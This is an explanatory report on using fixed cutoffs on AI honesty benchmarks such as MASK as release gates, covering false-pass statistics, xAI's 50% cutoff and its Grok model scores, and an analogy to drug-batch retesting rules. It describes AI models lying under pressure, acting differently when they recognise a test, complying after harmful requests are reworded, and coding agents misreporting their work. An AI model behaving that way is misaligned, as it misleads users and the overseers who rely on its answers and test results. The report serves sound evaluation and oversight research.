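# Fixed cutoffs on AI deception tests as release gates when the tests can be repeated

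## What a single pass on an honesty test shows

A release gate is a rule that a developer may release an AI model only if the model meets a stated condition. The condition can be a score below a chosen cutoff on a test of lying or deception. xAI, which makes the Grok chatbots, made a promise of this kind using an honesty test called MASK. The models discussed here are large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which produce text in reply to a written prompt.

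Outsiders can check a score against a numeric cutoff more easily than they can check a developer's claim that a model is honest enough. But test scores contain measurement error, and the developer may be free to repeat the test. This section starts with the case most favourable to a cutoff, in which a developer tests one finished model once.

### How a test turns answers into a rate

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) shows how an honesty benchmark (a standard set of test questions with a fixed way of scoring them) produces a score. Each question is built around a proposition with a checkable answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. A "pressure prompt", written by a person, puts the model in a situation where a false statement about the proposition would serve some other goal. Separately, the testers ask the model about it three times in neutral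 terms, and add two indirect questions if the answer is a yes or a no. If the neutral answers agree, they count as the model's belief. A second language model, the judge, then reads all the replies and records which answer each one commits to, and a short program compares the records.

A model lies on a question if its statement under pressure contradicts its belief. A model that believes a false figure and reports it both with and without pressure is inaccurate but honest. The dishonesty rate is the share of questions on which the model lies. Among ten models that Ren and colleagues list, it ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2.

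A model can get a low dishonesty rate by dodging questions, because evasive replies, like questions on which the model has no steady belief, stay in the total but do not count as lies. In the paper's main comparison, no model was plainly honest on more than 46% of questions, even though some lied on far fewer than half. The automatic scoring also makes mistakes. On 150 examples that Ren and colleagues labelled by hand, it agreed with their labels 86.4% of the time. Adding questions does not reduce this kind of error, and if the mistakes tend in one direction, they bias the dishonesty rate in that direction.

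### The reading and the true rate

Even if the judge scored every reply correctly, the test result would still contain chance error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, proposes treating a test's questions as a random sample from a much larger, unseen population of possible questions. On this view, a model's true dishonesty rate is the rate it would show over the whole population, and one run of the test only estimates it. The estimate differs from the true rate because the sample may contain unusually easy or hard questions, and because the model's replies vary, since language models usually pick their words partly at random. The variation in replies alone can be large. According to *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing test results, two runs of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two different models.

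Asking the same questions several times and averaging the scores reduces only the variation in the replies. In Miller's example, with right-or-wrong scoring and questions spread evenly from easy to hard, endless repetition would remove two thirds of the variance. The remaining third comes from the choice of questions, and only adding more questions reduces it.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, separates a model's performance on the questions in a benchmark from its performance on the broader set of similar questions, and shows that the broader figure has wider error bars. A release gate needs the broader figure, because users are unlikely to ask the exact questions in the test.

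### The guarantee, and a worked example

At most, a single pass shows that a model passed a test with a limited chance of a false pass, meaning a pass by a model whose true rate is at or above the cutoff. That chance is no more than α, a small probability that the developer chooses in advance, if the test meets three conditions. The model is fixed and tested only once. The questions are drawn independently and at random from the population, and are new to the model and its makers. The cutoff, the number of questions and the required margin below the cutoff are all set before anyone sees a result.

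If a model's true rate of lying is exactly at the cutoff, the number of lies it tells in n independent questions follows the binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a weighted coin. The pass mark is the largest number of lies for which this model has at most an α chance of telling that many or fewer. A model with a higher true rate is even less likely to score that low, so every model that ought to fail has at most an α chance of passing.

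When a test has many questions, the normal distribution gives nearly the same answer and is easier to use. *Does the proportion of defectives meet requirements?*, a page in NIST's statistics handbook, gives the formula for checking a factory's share of defective items against a limit. The standard error, the typical size of the chance error, is √(c(1 − c)/n), where c is the limit and n is the number of items. For a one-sided test at 95% confidence (α = 5%), the result must lie at least 1.645 standard errors from the limit. According to the handbook, the approximation is acceptable above about 30 items if the limit is not too close to 0 or 1. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) puts the minimum for language models at a few hundred questions.

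With 1,000 questions and a cutoff of 50%, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5/1,000), or about 1.6 percentage points, and 1.645 times that is 2.6 points. Only a reading of about 47.4% or lower supports the claim that the true rate is below 50%. (The exact binomial limit is 473 lies, or 47.3%.) A reading of 49% would pass a cutoff applied without this margin, but a model whose true rate is 50% or slightly more would often produce similar readings.

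| True dishonesty rate | Chance of a pass at any reading below 50% | Chance of a pass at 47.3% or lower |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | over 99% | 93% |
| 48% | 89% | 34% |
| 50% | 49% | 5% |
| 51% | 25% | 1% |
| 52% | 10% | 0.2% |

A model with a true rate of 51%, which the gate is meant to stop, passes a bare cutoff about one time in four. The margin reduces that to one in a hundred, but it also fails a model at 48%, which should pass, two times out of three (second row). Adding questions eases this trade-off slowly, because the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions. Reducing the margin from 2.6 points to one point takes a test of nearly 6,800 questions.

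Whether a model passes also depends on who bears the burden of proof. In the handbook's example, engineers test 200 wafers from a new process and find 26 defective, or 13%, compared with an old rate of at most 10%. The test statistic is below the critical value of 1.645, so they cannot conclude that the new process is worse. An honesty gate that worked the same way would hold a model back only if its measured rate were significantly above 50%, which means above 52.6% in the 1,000-question case. A model with a true rate of 51% would pass about 85% of the time. The guarantee instead requires the developer to show that the model's true rate is below the cutoff, so an inconclusive result counts as a fail.

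α limits how often a bad model passes, but the chance that a model which has passed is bad also depends on how many of the tested models are bad. Suppose 100 models take the test, 90 of them bad with a true rate of 50% and ten of them good with a true rate of 45%. With the margin in place, about four of the bad models and nine of the good ones pass, so nearly a third of the passes are false. *The Price of Correlated Tests* (Pollanen, 2026) works out the same effect for gates made of several tests. If there are 100 flawed candidates for every good one, and the developer wants 99% of cleared models to be good, the gate must clear flawed models at no more than about one ten-thousandth of the rate at which it clears good ones.

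### Questions that come in groups

The calculation treats every question as a separate piece of evidence, but test writers often produce questions in families, such as many variations on one template or several questions about one fact. A model that lies on one question in a family tends to lie on the others, so the tenth question adds little evidence beyond the first nine. On one reading-comprehension test with several questions per passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was about three times the naive one.

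*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the usual correction for tests that try to provoke harmful replies, and it also applies to tests for lying. The correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average size of a family and ρ is the correlation between answers within it. With families of 25 and a modest correlation of 0.1, the factor is 3.4, so 1,000 questions provide about as much information as 294 independent ones. The margin in the worked example grows from 2.6 points to 4.8. A developer who ignored the grouping and kept the line at 47.4% would have a false-pass risk of nearly 19% while reporting 5%.

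Repeated answers to one question form a family too. Kaur's example is a disclosure in which the AI company Anthropic reported that its model Claude 2 gave harmful output on four of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but counted prompts, so readers cannot work out the share of responses that were harmful, which is closer to what users would encounter. Anyone reporting an honesty test that samples several answers per question has to state whether they counted questions or answers.

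Whole tests can also miss the same flaws, which limits what a developer gains by requiring a pass on several of them. In one configuration of Pollanen's model, eight independent tests are enough to make 99% of cleared AI models good. If the tests' underlying scores have a correlation of 0.5, reaching 99% takes 5,182 tests, and the gate then rejects more than 90% of good models.

### Four ways to lose the guarantee

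The guarantee assumes one model, one run, new questions, and rules that nobody adjusts after seeing results. Grouped questions call for a wider margin, but repetition breaks these assumptions outright. It can do so in four ways:

- The developer re-runs the test on an unchanged model until a reading passes, as drug makers have done with failed batches (a US court took up the practice in a case against Barr Laboratories).
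- The developer tests several models, or several versions of one model, and releases the one with the lowest reading, which probably owes part of its position to luck.
- The developer trains the model against the test, so that the reading falls on these questions and perhaps on no others.
- The developer uses the same questions for release after release, and each result influences how the next model is built.

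Pollanen gives two warnings about his own bounds, which match the first two items. Re-checking a bound as data accumulate invalidates it, and a bound on the average cleared model does not apply to a winner picked afterwards. The last item is the hardest to notice because each test may look correct on its own. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues point out in *Guilt Free Data Reuse* that standard statistical methods assume the analyst chose the procedure before examining the data, but in practice people share and reuse data and choose new analyses based on earlier results.

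A stricter margin can make up for re-running the test and for picking among models, as long as the developer counts every attempt. It cannot make up for training on the test questions, because they are then no longer a random sample for that model.

### From the test to real use

If none of this happened and the pass is sound, it supports a claim about one population of questions. Kaur lists three conditions for inferring behaviour in deployment from test results. The first, statistical sufficiency, requires enough questions to tell a real difference from noise, and is the only one that a margin addresses. The second, distributional validity, requires test inputs that represent what the model will meet in use. The third, structural generalization, requires that a good result reflect a lasting property of the model rather than the model having learned to pass the test.

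Adding more questions cannot make up for failing the second condition. A model might misbehave only on a type of request that is nearly absent from the test but very common in use, and a perfect score would then put no upper limit on how often users see the misbehavior. Kaur compared two widely used sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real queries to chatbots and found the test prompts more than three times as similar to each other as to the real ones. The real queries were only ordinary traffic, and deliberate attacks on a deployed model may look much more like the test prompts.

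An honesty test can overstate or understate how often a model misleads users. MASK is designed to put models under pressure to lie, so a rate of 45% does not mean that users hear a lie in 45% of conversations. But it counts only explicit falsehoods about checkable facts, so misleading by omission does not hurt a model's score.

The third condition is harder to check. Safety-trained models that refuse a plainly worded harmful request have complied when attackers put it in the past tense, translated it or wrapped it in role-play. Kaur takes this as evidence that a model can behave well on particular wordings without being generally disposed to do so. A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested, which is known as evaluation awareness. Ren and colleagues tried to limit this awareness by having people write the prompts and by avoiding placeholder names such as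 "ABC Company", which can make a scenario look like a test. There is little official guidance on these problems. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from a group of nine countries and the European Union, asks evaluators to check whether a test measures the intended concept and whether its results carry over to real conditions. But it mostly covers tests of what models can do, and it excludes tests of how they tend to behave, which include honesty tests.

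A developer also needs a reason to set the cutoff at 50% rather than 20% or 5%. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) propose starting from a risk tolerance, a level of harm that society is willing to accept. They follow the example of aviation, where the US regulator allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. The developer then uses step-by-step scenarios and expert estimates to work out which result on which test corresponds to that tolerance, and what safeguards it must have in place once a model reaches that result. Campos and colleagues call the test measure a key risk indicator. A dishonesty rate could serve as one if somebody had estimated how much harm a given rate of lying under pressure would cause. They found in early 2025 that no AI developer had explicitly set such a risk tolerance.

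## xAI's cutoff on the MASK benchmark, 2025 to 2026

From August 2025 to June 2026, xAI's published conditions for releasing a model included a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK. During that period, xAI reported rates from 27% to 71.9% for at least five models, and it released the model that scored 71.9%. The framework that replaced these conditions on 30 June 2026 has no honesty cutoff.

### How the number became a rule

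The 50% figure first appeared in February 2025, in xAI's draft framework for future models. A table in the draft gave the limit as "<X% lying on MASK", with "e.g. <50%" underneath, so the number was a placeholder. xAI listed scores by human experts or existing models beside each proposed limit for its tests of dangerous knowledge and hacking skill. It listed none for MASK and did not explain why it chose 50%. Of the models that Ren and colleagues listed the next month, Grok 2 would have failed and Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have passed easily.

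xAI turned the placeholder into a rule on 20 August 2025. In its Risk Management Framework, xAI (2025) gave its criterion for deployment as "maintaining a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK". The criterion belongs to the part of the framework on loss of control, meaning situations in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. xAI's reasoning is that a tendency to deceive makes such situations more likely. The draft had also proposed limits on how far a model values power and resists having its values changed, but xAI dropped those, which left MASK as the only numeric limit in that part.

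xAI's way of counting lies follows Ren and colleagues. In xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), a report on the model's test results and safeguards, the company gives the number of questions as 1,000 and defines lying as knowingly making false statements "intended to be received as true", a definition that became important a year later. xAI lists MASK among public benchmarks, so the people who build its models can read the questions. None of its cards gives a separate score on a held-out set, questions kept from those people.

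The August framework left most of the test's conditions open, including which instructions the model would receive, whether it would reason before answering, and which version xAI would test. The rule had no margin, so a score of 49.9% satisfied it as well as one of 10%. The framework did not require an outside tester or specify what xAI would do if a model failed.

xAI also made an exception for some types of release, writing that their expected benefits may outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark. Its example was a model that could help hackers but would help defenders more. The February draft contained the same exception, but next to it was a stricter rule that safeguards are adequate only if a model's scores are within the stated thresholds. xAI left that rule out in August.

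### Grok 4: a pass for a model already on sale

*Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) describes how xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card, the safety report that AI developers normally publish with a new model. xAI published the card on 20 August, the same day as the framework, and reported a dishonesty rate of 0.43. The rule could not have stopped this release, because xAI adopted the rule more than a month after the model came out.

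A pass is sound only if nobody adjusts the cutoff after seeing the result. There is no sign that xAI chose 50% to suit Grok 4, since the figure was already in the February draft. But that figure was a placeholder, which is easy to change, and xAI made it binding only when it published the score. The timing matters little here because the score is so far below the cutoff. If Grok 4's true rate were 50%, a test of 1,000 independent questions would give 43% or less fewer than once in 100,000 tries.

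A more serious limitation is that xAI tested Grok 4 with an instruction to be honest in the system prompt, the standing text that a model receives before a user's messages. xAI found that this "sharply reduces" deception, but it did not publish the rate without the instruction. It also gave a MASK score only for the version that businesses use through its programming interface (the API), not for the version on its website. So the 43% applies to Grok 4 with that particular instruction. This is a reasonable way to test a product if every user gets the same instruction, but the framework did not require specific wording, so xAI could change it from one model to the next.

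### Grok Code Fast 1: a fail and a release

xAI published the *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), for a model that writes and edits software, six days after the framework. xAI measured a dishonesty rate of 71.9% on the version it released. That rate is almost 14 standard errors above the cutoff, too far to be explained by chance.

xAI offered a partial explanation for the high rate. Its safety training teaches the model to answer every request that does not clearly aim at a prohibited activity such as violence or hacking. A MASK prompt that pushes a model towards a false statement is usually not a request of that kind, so a model trained this way may simply go along with it.

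xAI gave two reasons for releasing the model anyway. It did not expect people to use a coding model widely as a general assistant, so it said the MASK results "do not currently pose serious concerns". It also found the model weaker than Grok 4 on tests of dangerous knowledge and skills, and concluded the overall risk was low. xAI did not mention the 50% cutoff or invoke the exception for releases whose benefits outweigh the risks.

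*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the 50% threshold "comically bad" and points out that xAI broke it within a week without acknowledging it. The author also doubts that any serious analysis of loss of control would exclude coding agents. I think this last objection is the post's strongest, because a coding agent edits files and runs commands, and users often rely on the agent's own account of what it did.

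xAI's evidence does not settle the matter either way. It ran MASK through the API, without the software that lets the model act as a coding agent, so the 71.9% shows little about how often the model misreports its work. It ran the test at all because, as it acknowledged in the same card, customers can use the model for general chat. A year later xAI did measure honesty in coding. Its internal FalseClaimBench, which it reported for Grok 4.5, compares an agent's claims about edits, fixes and commands with the real state of the files, and 84% of that model's reports were fully true. This suggests that xAI itself came to see false claims by coding agents as worth tracking.

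The release breached the rule as worded, though xAI could argue that the exception covered it. The company did not make that argument in the model card. Whether it was a breach makes little practical difference to outsiders, because after August 2025 they could no longer treat a release as evidence that the model had met the cutoff and had to look up its MASK score.

### Grok 4 Fast and Grok 4.1: which mode has to pass?

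xAI's next model could answer with or without a stretch of reasoning first. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), dated 19 September, presents the option to skip reasoning as a feature for uses that need the quickest replies. Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning* (2025), a page in the company's catalogue of AI models, gives a MASK dishonesty rate of 0.47 with reasoning and 0.63 without it.

One mode was below the cutoff and the other well above it, and the framework did not specify which one counted. On its page, Microsoft treats the higher rate as a limitation that users can reduce by switching reasoning on and asking for honesty, which leaves the safeguard to the customer. A stricter reading of the rule would require every mode on sale to pass, since a customer who chooses the faster mode gets the model that lied on 63% of the questions. The tests used a near-final version of the model,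 and a later change could have raised or lowered the rate.

xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) followed on 17 November. This time xAI had trained the model to be honest, in addition to using its normal system prompt. The readings were 0.49 for the version that reasons first (Thinking) and 0.46 for the version that answers directly (Non-Thinking). Both were below 50%.

The table shows how informative each reading is about the true rate. The last column assumes a single run of 1,000 independent questions and a model whose true rate is exactly at the cutoff.

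| Model and mode | Reading | Below 50%? | Chance of a reading this low or lower if the true rate is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 43% | Yes | Under 0.001% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 71.9% | No | Nearly 100% |
| Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | 47% | Yes | 3% |
| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | 63% | No | Nearly 100% |
| Grok 4.1 Thinking | 49% | Yes | 27% |
| Grok 4.1 Non-Thinking | 46% | Yes | 0.6% |

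Grok 4.1 Thinking met the rule as xAI wrote it, but its measured lie rate of 49% is weak evidence that its true rate was below 50%. To pass with the margin from the previous section, it would have needed 473 lies or fewer, and it told about 490. A model with a true rate of exactly 50%, which ought to fail, would score 49% or lower more than a quarter of the time. The result is compatible with a true rate as high as 51.6%.

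Grok 4 Fast with reasoning is below the cutoff by only slightly more than the margin. If MASK's questions came in families like those in the earlier example, the margin would rise to 4.8 points, and a reading would have to be about 45.2% or lower. Of the six readings, only Grok 4's would be low enough.

The effect of the honesty training is hard to judge from these figures. xAI reported that Grok 4.1 lied less often as a result, presumably compared with the same model before that training, but it did not publish the earlier rate. In the same table, both versions of Grok 4.1 scored worse than Grok 4. The six-point gap between Grok 4 and Grok 4.1 Thinking is larger than chance would usually produce, but part of it could come from a different system prompt. xAI did not say whether the two models had the same one. The later discussion of OpenAI's experiments covers how this kind of training affects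 the test itself.

Reasoning did not have a consistent effect either. The dishonesty rate was much lower with reasoning in Grok 4 Fast and slightly higher with it in Grok 4.1, though the second difference is small enough to be noise. Testing only one mode would therefore not have shown xAI that the other was at least as honest.

### Grok 4.20: the same cutoff, a different test

xAI had a chance to repair the rule at the end of the year. On 30 December 2025 it published a new Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, written in part to comply with a Californian law on AI transparency. By then, one model and one mode of another had exceeded the cutoff. xAI (2025) nevertheless kept the cutoff in exactly the same words, along with the exception for releases whose benefits outweigh the risks. It did not add a margin, a rule about modes or a procedure for models that fail.

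xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), published on 7 April, reported a dishonesty rate of 0.27 on "a modified version of the MASK dataset" but did not describe the modification. The results table lists Grok 4's 0.43 alongside the new figure, and xAI concluded that the new model was "significantly more honest than Grok 4", possibly because it had become better at following instructions.

That conclusion holds only if both models were tested on the same questions. The 0.43 is identical to the figure xAI published in August 2025 for the original questions. A new run could have produced the same number, but it seems more likely that xAI reused the old one. The company did update some of Grok 4's other scores in this card, such as its score on a virology test, which was 0.60 in earlier cards and is 0.55 in this one. If the 0.43 is the old result, readers can't tell from the card how much of the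 16-point improvement came from the model and how much from the change of test.

A change of this kind can make a cutoff ineffective even when the developer has good reasons for it. Suppose a model fails because it lies on 600 of 1,000 questions, or 60%. The developer decides, perhaps correctly, that 150 of those replies should not count as lies. The rate falls to 45% and the model passes, although its answers to users would be the same. The developer would have to reconsider what rate is acceptable on the new test, and at the very least run some older models on both versions to see how the scores correspond. xAI's frameworks allowed it to revise its list of benchmarks but had no provision for revising the cutoff to match.

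xAI also offers Grok 4.20 in a multi-agent mode, in which several agents work on a request together. xAI gave no MASK result for this mode, because the test replaces the system prompt and so interferes with the instructions that each agent needs. The rule therefore said nothing about a product that xAI was selling. This was a limitation of the test, and xAI was open about it.

xAI gave outside testers an early version of the model, which they audited for deceptive and scheming behaviour, but the card does not include their findings. The MASK result came from xAI, as did the others.

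### The framework of June 2026

xAI dropped the cutoff in the version of its framework that took effect on 30 June 2026, which does not mention MASK or set a numeric limit for any test (xAI, 2026). The company commits to release a model only if it has determined that the risks are "acceptable", and the final decision reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". That evidence includes attempts by human experts to make the model misbehave and an assessment of how reliable the tests were. xAI still trains its models against deception and tests for it.

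A 50% cutoff on one public benchmark was a crude rule. A panel that looks at several kinds of evidence could stop a model that scored 30% on MASK but deceived its users in other ways. The new framework also calls for "appropriate safety margins", which the old one lacked, but xAI does not say how large the margins are or what they are measured from. Under the old rule, a blogger could see from two public documents that Grok Code Fast 1 had failed, whereas outsiders have no comparable way to find out whether a model has failed an overall judgment.

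### MASK-Rectified

Two weeks later, on 14 July, the company published a model card for Grok 4.5, this time under the business name SpaceXAI. The revised version of xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026), dated 20 July, gives a dishonesty rate of 0.67% on a test called MASK-Rectified. xAI describes the result as "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result", which fits the new framework.

According to a footnote, the rectified test corrects MASK's grading so that a reply does not count as a lie if the model is obviously and knowingly role-playing rather than "asserting a genuine belief". This follows from the definition of lying that xAI had used since Grok 4. If a user asks a model to write a dishonest character's lines, nobody is supposed to believe them, so counting them as lies would make the model look more dishonest than it is.

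Pressure and role-play are hard to separate because a prompt that gives a model a reason to lie will often also give it a part to play, such as the spokesman of a company that wants to deny a fault in its product. The model's statement may be role-play and still mislead the customer who reads it. The number of these cases that the rectified grading excuses depends on what the grader accepts as "obviously" playing a part. xAI has not published the criteria or examples of replies that it reclassified.

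The fall from 27% to 0.67% could therefore mean that Grok 4.5 almost never lies, that most of what MASK had counted as lies was role-play, or some of each. Scoring Grok 4.20 on the rectified test or Grok 4.5 on the original one would have helped to separate these explanations, but xAI reported neither score and did not re-score any older model.

The 0.67% figure suggests a further change, because one run of 1,000 questions can only give a multiple of 0.1%. xAI must have used a different number of questions, left some out of the total, or averaged several runs. Each would require a different margin, and xAI does not state in the card which it did.

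xAI released Grok 4.6 on 12 August and revised its model card on 17 August. The list of changes in xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) includes corrected results for MASK and three other tests, but it does not give the earlier MASK figure or the cause of the error. The corrected dishonesty rate is 1.90%, compared with 0.67% for Grok 4.5. Both rates are far below a 50% cutoff, so the correction did not affect the release. If xAI had still been applying a cutoff and the error had been large enough to change whether the model passed, the company would have discovered the mistake five days after releasing the model.

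xAI had already made a similar correction in the Grok 4.1 card, where it disclosed that a test of whether its models refuse harmful requests in six languages had used only the English prompts in earlier cards. A statistical margin does not protect against such mistakes because it allows only for random variation. An outside tester who repeated the measurement before release would have been more likely to catch them.

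The model that scored 1.90% is also no longer xAI's newest. Google Cloud's *xAI Grok models*, which lists the models its customers can use, already includes Grok 4.7.

### How many runs are behind each reading?

None of these documents says how many times xAI ran MASK on a model, or how many versions it tested before choosing one to release. xAI does seem to test its models repeatedly in general. It evaluated the safety of Grok 4.20 "throughout its training process", and under the June 2026 framework it assesses "various checkpoints or versions of a model". Repeated testing is ordinary practice, and a developer that tested only once, at the end, would find problems too late to fix them easily.

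There is no evidence that xAI repeated the test to get a pass. A company re-running MASK until it got a result below 50% would hardly have published 71.9% for one model and let 63% stand for a mode of another. But the calculations above are valid only for a single attempt. Whether a result like Grok 4.1's 49% was the only one or the lowest of several matters a great deal, and the rule did not require xAI to disclose this.

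The June framework leaves this just as open. It lists "another round" of identifying, analysing and judging risks among the steps xAI may take to make sure a model's risks are acceptable before going ahead. It does not limit the number of rounds or specify how earlier results should count if a later round comes out better.

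## Retesting a failed drug batch: the Barr Laboratories judgment

xAI's frameworks left open what a passing result is worth after an earlier failure. US drug makers have had an answer since February 1993, when the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey, in *United States of America v. Barr Laboratories Inc*, ruled on how a manufacturer may retest a batch that has failed a quality test. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, then built much of the ruling into its guidance for the industry.

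Before selling a batch, a drug maker tests samples of it against fixed limits. An assay, for example, measures the amount of active ingredient, which may have to be between 90% and 110% of the amount on the label. A result outside the limits is called "out of specification". It may mean that the batch is bad, or that the analyst made a mistake in testing a good one. A manager has a reason to prefer the second explanation, because a bad batch has to be thrown away.

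### How Barr handled failing results

FDA inspectors had criticised Barr since 1989 for failing to investigate bad results or explain its retests. Judge Alfred Wolin found that until recently the company had released batches based on selective data. In some microbiological tests, it had thrown away the first result without evaluating it.

By the 1992 hearings, Barr had a more orderly routine for chemical tests. After a failed result, the laboratory first looked for a mistake. If it found none, two other analysts retested the same sample. Barr released the batch if both retests and the average of all three results were within the limits.

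Under this routine, results of 89, 91 and 91 would pass a lower limit of 90. An FDA inspector testified that if all three results lie within the instrument's precision, it is a "real gamble" to assume that the true value is 91. The routine also retested only batches that failed, so a bad batch could go on sale either by passing its first test by luck or by passing a retest.

### What the court decided

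The government argued that a single failing result means the batch fails, unless the firm can invalidate that result. Barr argued that a batch has not failed until further tests confirm the result. Judge Wolin rejected both positions and ruled that the value of a retest depends on what an investigation finds.

The firm must investigate a failed result before retesting. If the investigation shows that the analyst made an error, a limited retest replaces the faulty result. If it is inconclusive, the firm needs more extensive retesting to tell an anomaly from a bad batch. If the fault lies in the manufacturing, the first result was genuine and "additional testing alone cannot infuse the product with quality". The firm's written procedure must also set in advance the point at which retesting ends. If the results are unsatisfactory by then, the firm must reject the batch.

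Wolin did not set a number of retests, which he considered a matter of scientific judgment, but he ruled that Barr's two passes in three were not enough. A footnote, based on the FDA inspector's testimony, adds that three in four or five in six would not be enough either, but "possibly 7 of 8" would. He also told firms to generally avoid averaging test results, because an average hides the differences between them.

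Wolin ordered the recall of 12 of the 15 batches the government wanted recalled. One of the 12 was a batch of the painkiller hydrocodone that had failed an assay and then passed two retests. Wolin was not satisfied with what he called a 66% chance that the passing results were right. Two passes in three tests do not amount to a two-thirds chance that a batch is good, but Barr had no other grounds for preferring the passes. Wolin let a batch of the thyroid drug propylthiouracil stay on sale, although it had also failed and then passed. Barr had documented the analyst's errors there and repeated the test with the correct reference standards.

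### The FDA's procedure

The FDA instructed its inspectors on the ruling within months, in the *Guide to Inspections of Pharmaceutical Quality Control Laboratories* (1993). It published final guidance for manufacturers in 2006, and in 2022 it issued a revision that the FDA describes as updating terms and clarifying the passages on outliers and averaging. The current version, the FDA's *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022), is not legally binding, although it rests on regulations that are. It sets out the following steps:

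1. The analyst reports the failing result, and a supervisor checks the method, calculations, instruments and reference solutions, if possible before anyone discards the tested material. If there is clear evidence of a laboratory error, the laboratory invalidates the result and a retest replaces it.
2. If there is no such evidence, the firm also reviews how it made the batch, and it may retest. A written procedure fixes the maximum number of retests in advance, and the laboratory does not adjust that number in response to the results.
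3. When retesting ends, the firm evaluates the batch. If the results are unsatisfactory, it rejects the batch or holds it for further investigation.
4. The firm does not average the original failure with the retests. If a result of 89 is followed by 90 and 91, the average of 90 meets the limit, but the retests tend to confirm that the batch is weak.
5. The laboratory keeps all the data, including results it has invalidated, and the firm considers every valid result, pass or fail, when it decides on release.

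The FDA wants to stop "testing into compliance", which means repeating a test until the batch passes and then disregarding the failures. A firm can still release a batch after an unexplained failure. In the FDA's example, a first assay gives 89.5% against a limit of 90%, and seven retests give between 98.8% and 99.1%. If a full investigation finds nothing wrong with production and the other tests agree with the retests, the firm might release the batch.

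These rules work only if somebody can find out how many tests were run. Under the 1993 guide, inspectors are to compare analysts' notebooks with the official worksheets, because earlier inspections had found laboratories copying only the good data from loose sheets, and had even found test values written on desk calendars. Barr later agreed to stricter rules in a consent order. According to the trade publication Pink Sheet, the order required Barr to report to the FDA, for two years, any failing results on the products it reintroduced, even when it could not find the cause, except for clearly documented laboratory errors.

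BioPharm International's *A History of the OOS Problem* (2007) agrees that testing into compliance is fallacious but criticizes much of the remedy. It argues that "seven passes to overcome one failure", a rule some companies adopted after the ruling, has no scientific basis, because the right number depends on how much the product and the test vary. It objects more strongly to requiring an investigation before any retest. Some good batches fail by chance, and a laboratory that has to find a cause will be tempted to blame an error that never happened. This objection is serious for tests of language models, whose results can vary a lot from run to run.

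### The chance of passing in several runs

If a developer tests an unchanged model k times and each run independently passes with probability q, all k runs fail with probability (1 − q)^k. At least one therefore passes with probability 1 − (1 − q)^k.

In the first section, a model with a true rate of 51% had about a 25.3% chance of passing a bare 50% cutoff on 1,000 questions. If the developer draws new questions for each run, the model has a 77% chance of passing at least once in five runs and a 95% chance in ten. A developer that keeps running the test this way will eventually get a pass for any model with a nonzero chance of passing.

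Most benchmarks have a fixed list of questions, however, so a re-run does not draw a new sample. Only randomness in the model's replies and the grader can change the measured lie rate. Let p_i be the probability that a run counts question i as a lie. If the outcomes are independent, the variance of the measured lie rate over n questions is the sum of p_i(1 − p_i) divided by n². A question that is always or never counted as a lie adds nothing to this variance, and one that is counted as a lie half the time adds the most.

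Suppose a model always lies on 410 of a fixed list of 1,000 questions, never lies on 390 and lies half the time on the other 200. Its average lie rate is 51%. If p_i is the chance that it lies on question i, the sum of p_i(1 − p_i) is 200 × 0.25 = 50, so the standard deviation of the measured rate is √50/1,000, or 0.7 percentage points, compared with 1.6 when the questions are new each time. One run has about a 7% chance of passing a 50% cutoff with no added margin, and ten runs have about a 51% chance of at least one pass.

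| Test of a model with an average of 51% | One run | Five runs | Ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions each run, any reading below 50% passes | 25% | 77% | 95% |
| New questions each run, 47.3% or lower passes | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| The fixed list above, any reading below 50% passes | 7% | 30% | 51% |

Using a fixed list of questions reduces the benefit of re-running the test, but the list itself may happen to favor the model. About 8% of lists drawn from the same population would give this model an average of 49% or lower, even though its true rate is 51%. On a list where it averages 49%, the model would pass about nine runs in ten. The repeated passes would look like independent confirmation, but every run would use the same unrepresentative questions.

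The margin from the first section limits the effect of both kinds of luck on a single run. If a model's true rate is exactly 50% and it answers a fifth of the questions at random, as in the example, the chance of a false pass is about 5% in one run. If the developer takes the best of ten runs, the chance rises to about 14% with the same list of questions, or 38% with new questions for each run.

The problem is that the developer can count only its best run. If it instead commits to ten runs on the fixed list and uses their average, the model that averages 51% scores below 50% less than once in 100,000 attempts. The FDA allows such averaging when the written test method defines the average of several complete tests as a single result. It objects to adding tests after a failure and averaging the failing result with the new ones. A developer that wants several separate chances to pass has to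 make each one harder to pass, as clinical trials do when they plan to analyze their data more than once.

### How much language models vary between runs

In the example, the model's answers never change on 80% of the questions. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, found a similar share in a test of programming skill. They had 16 models attempt each of 99 recent problems five times, and an automatic judge checked the solutions. On average, a model got the same result all five times, pass or fail, on 79.7% of the problems.

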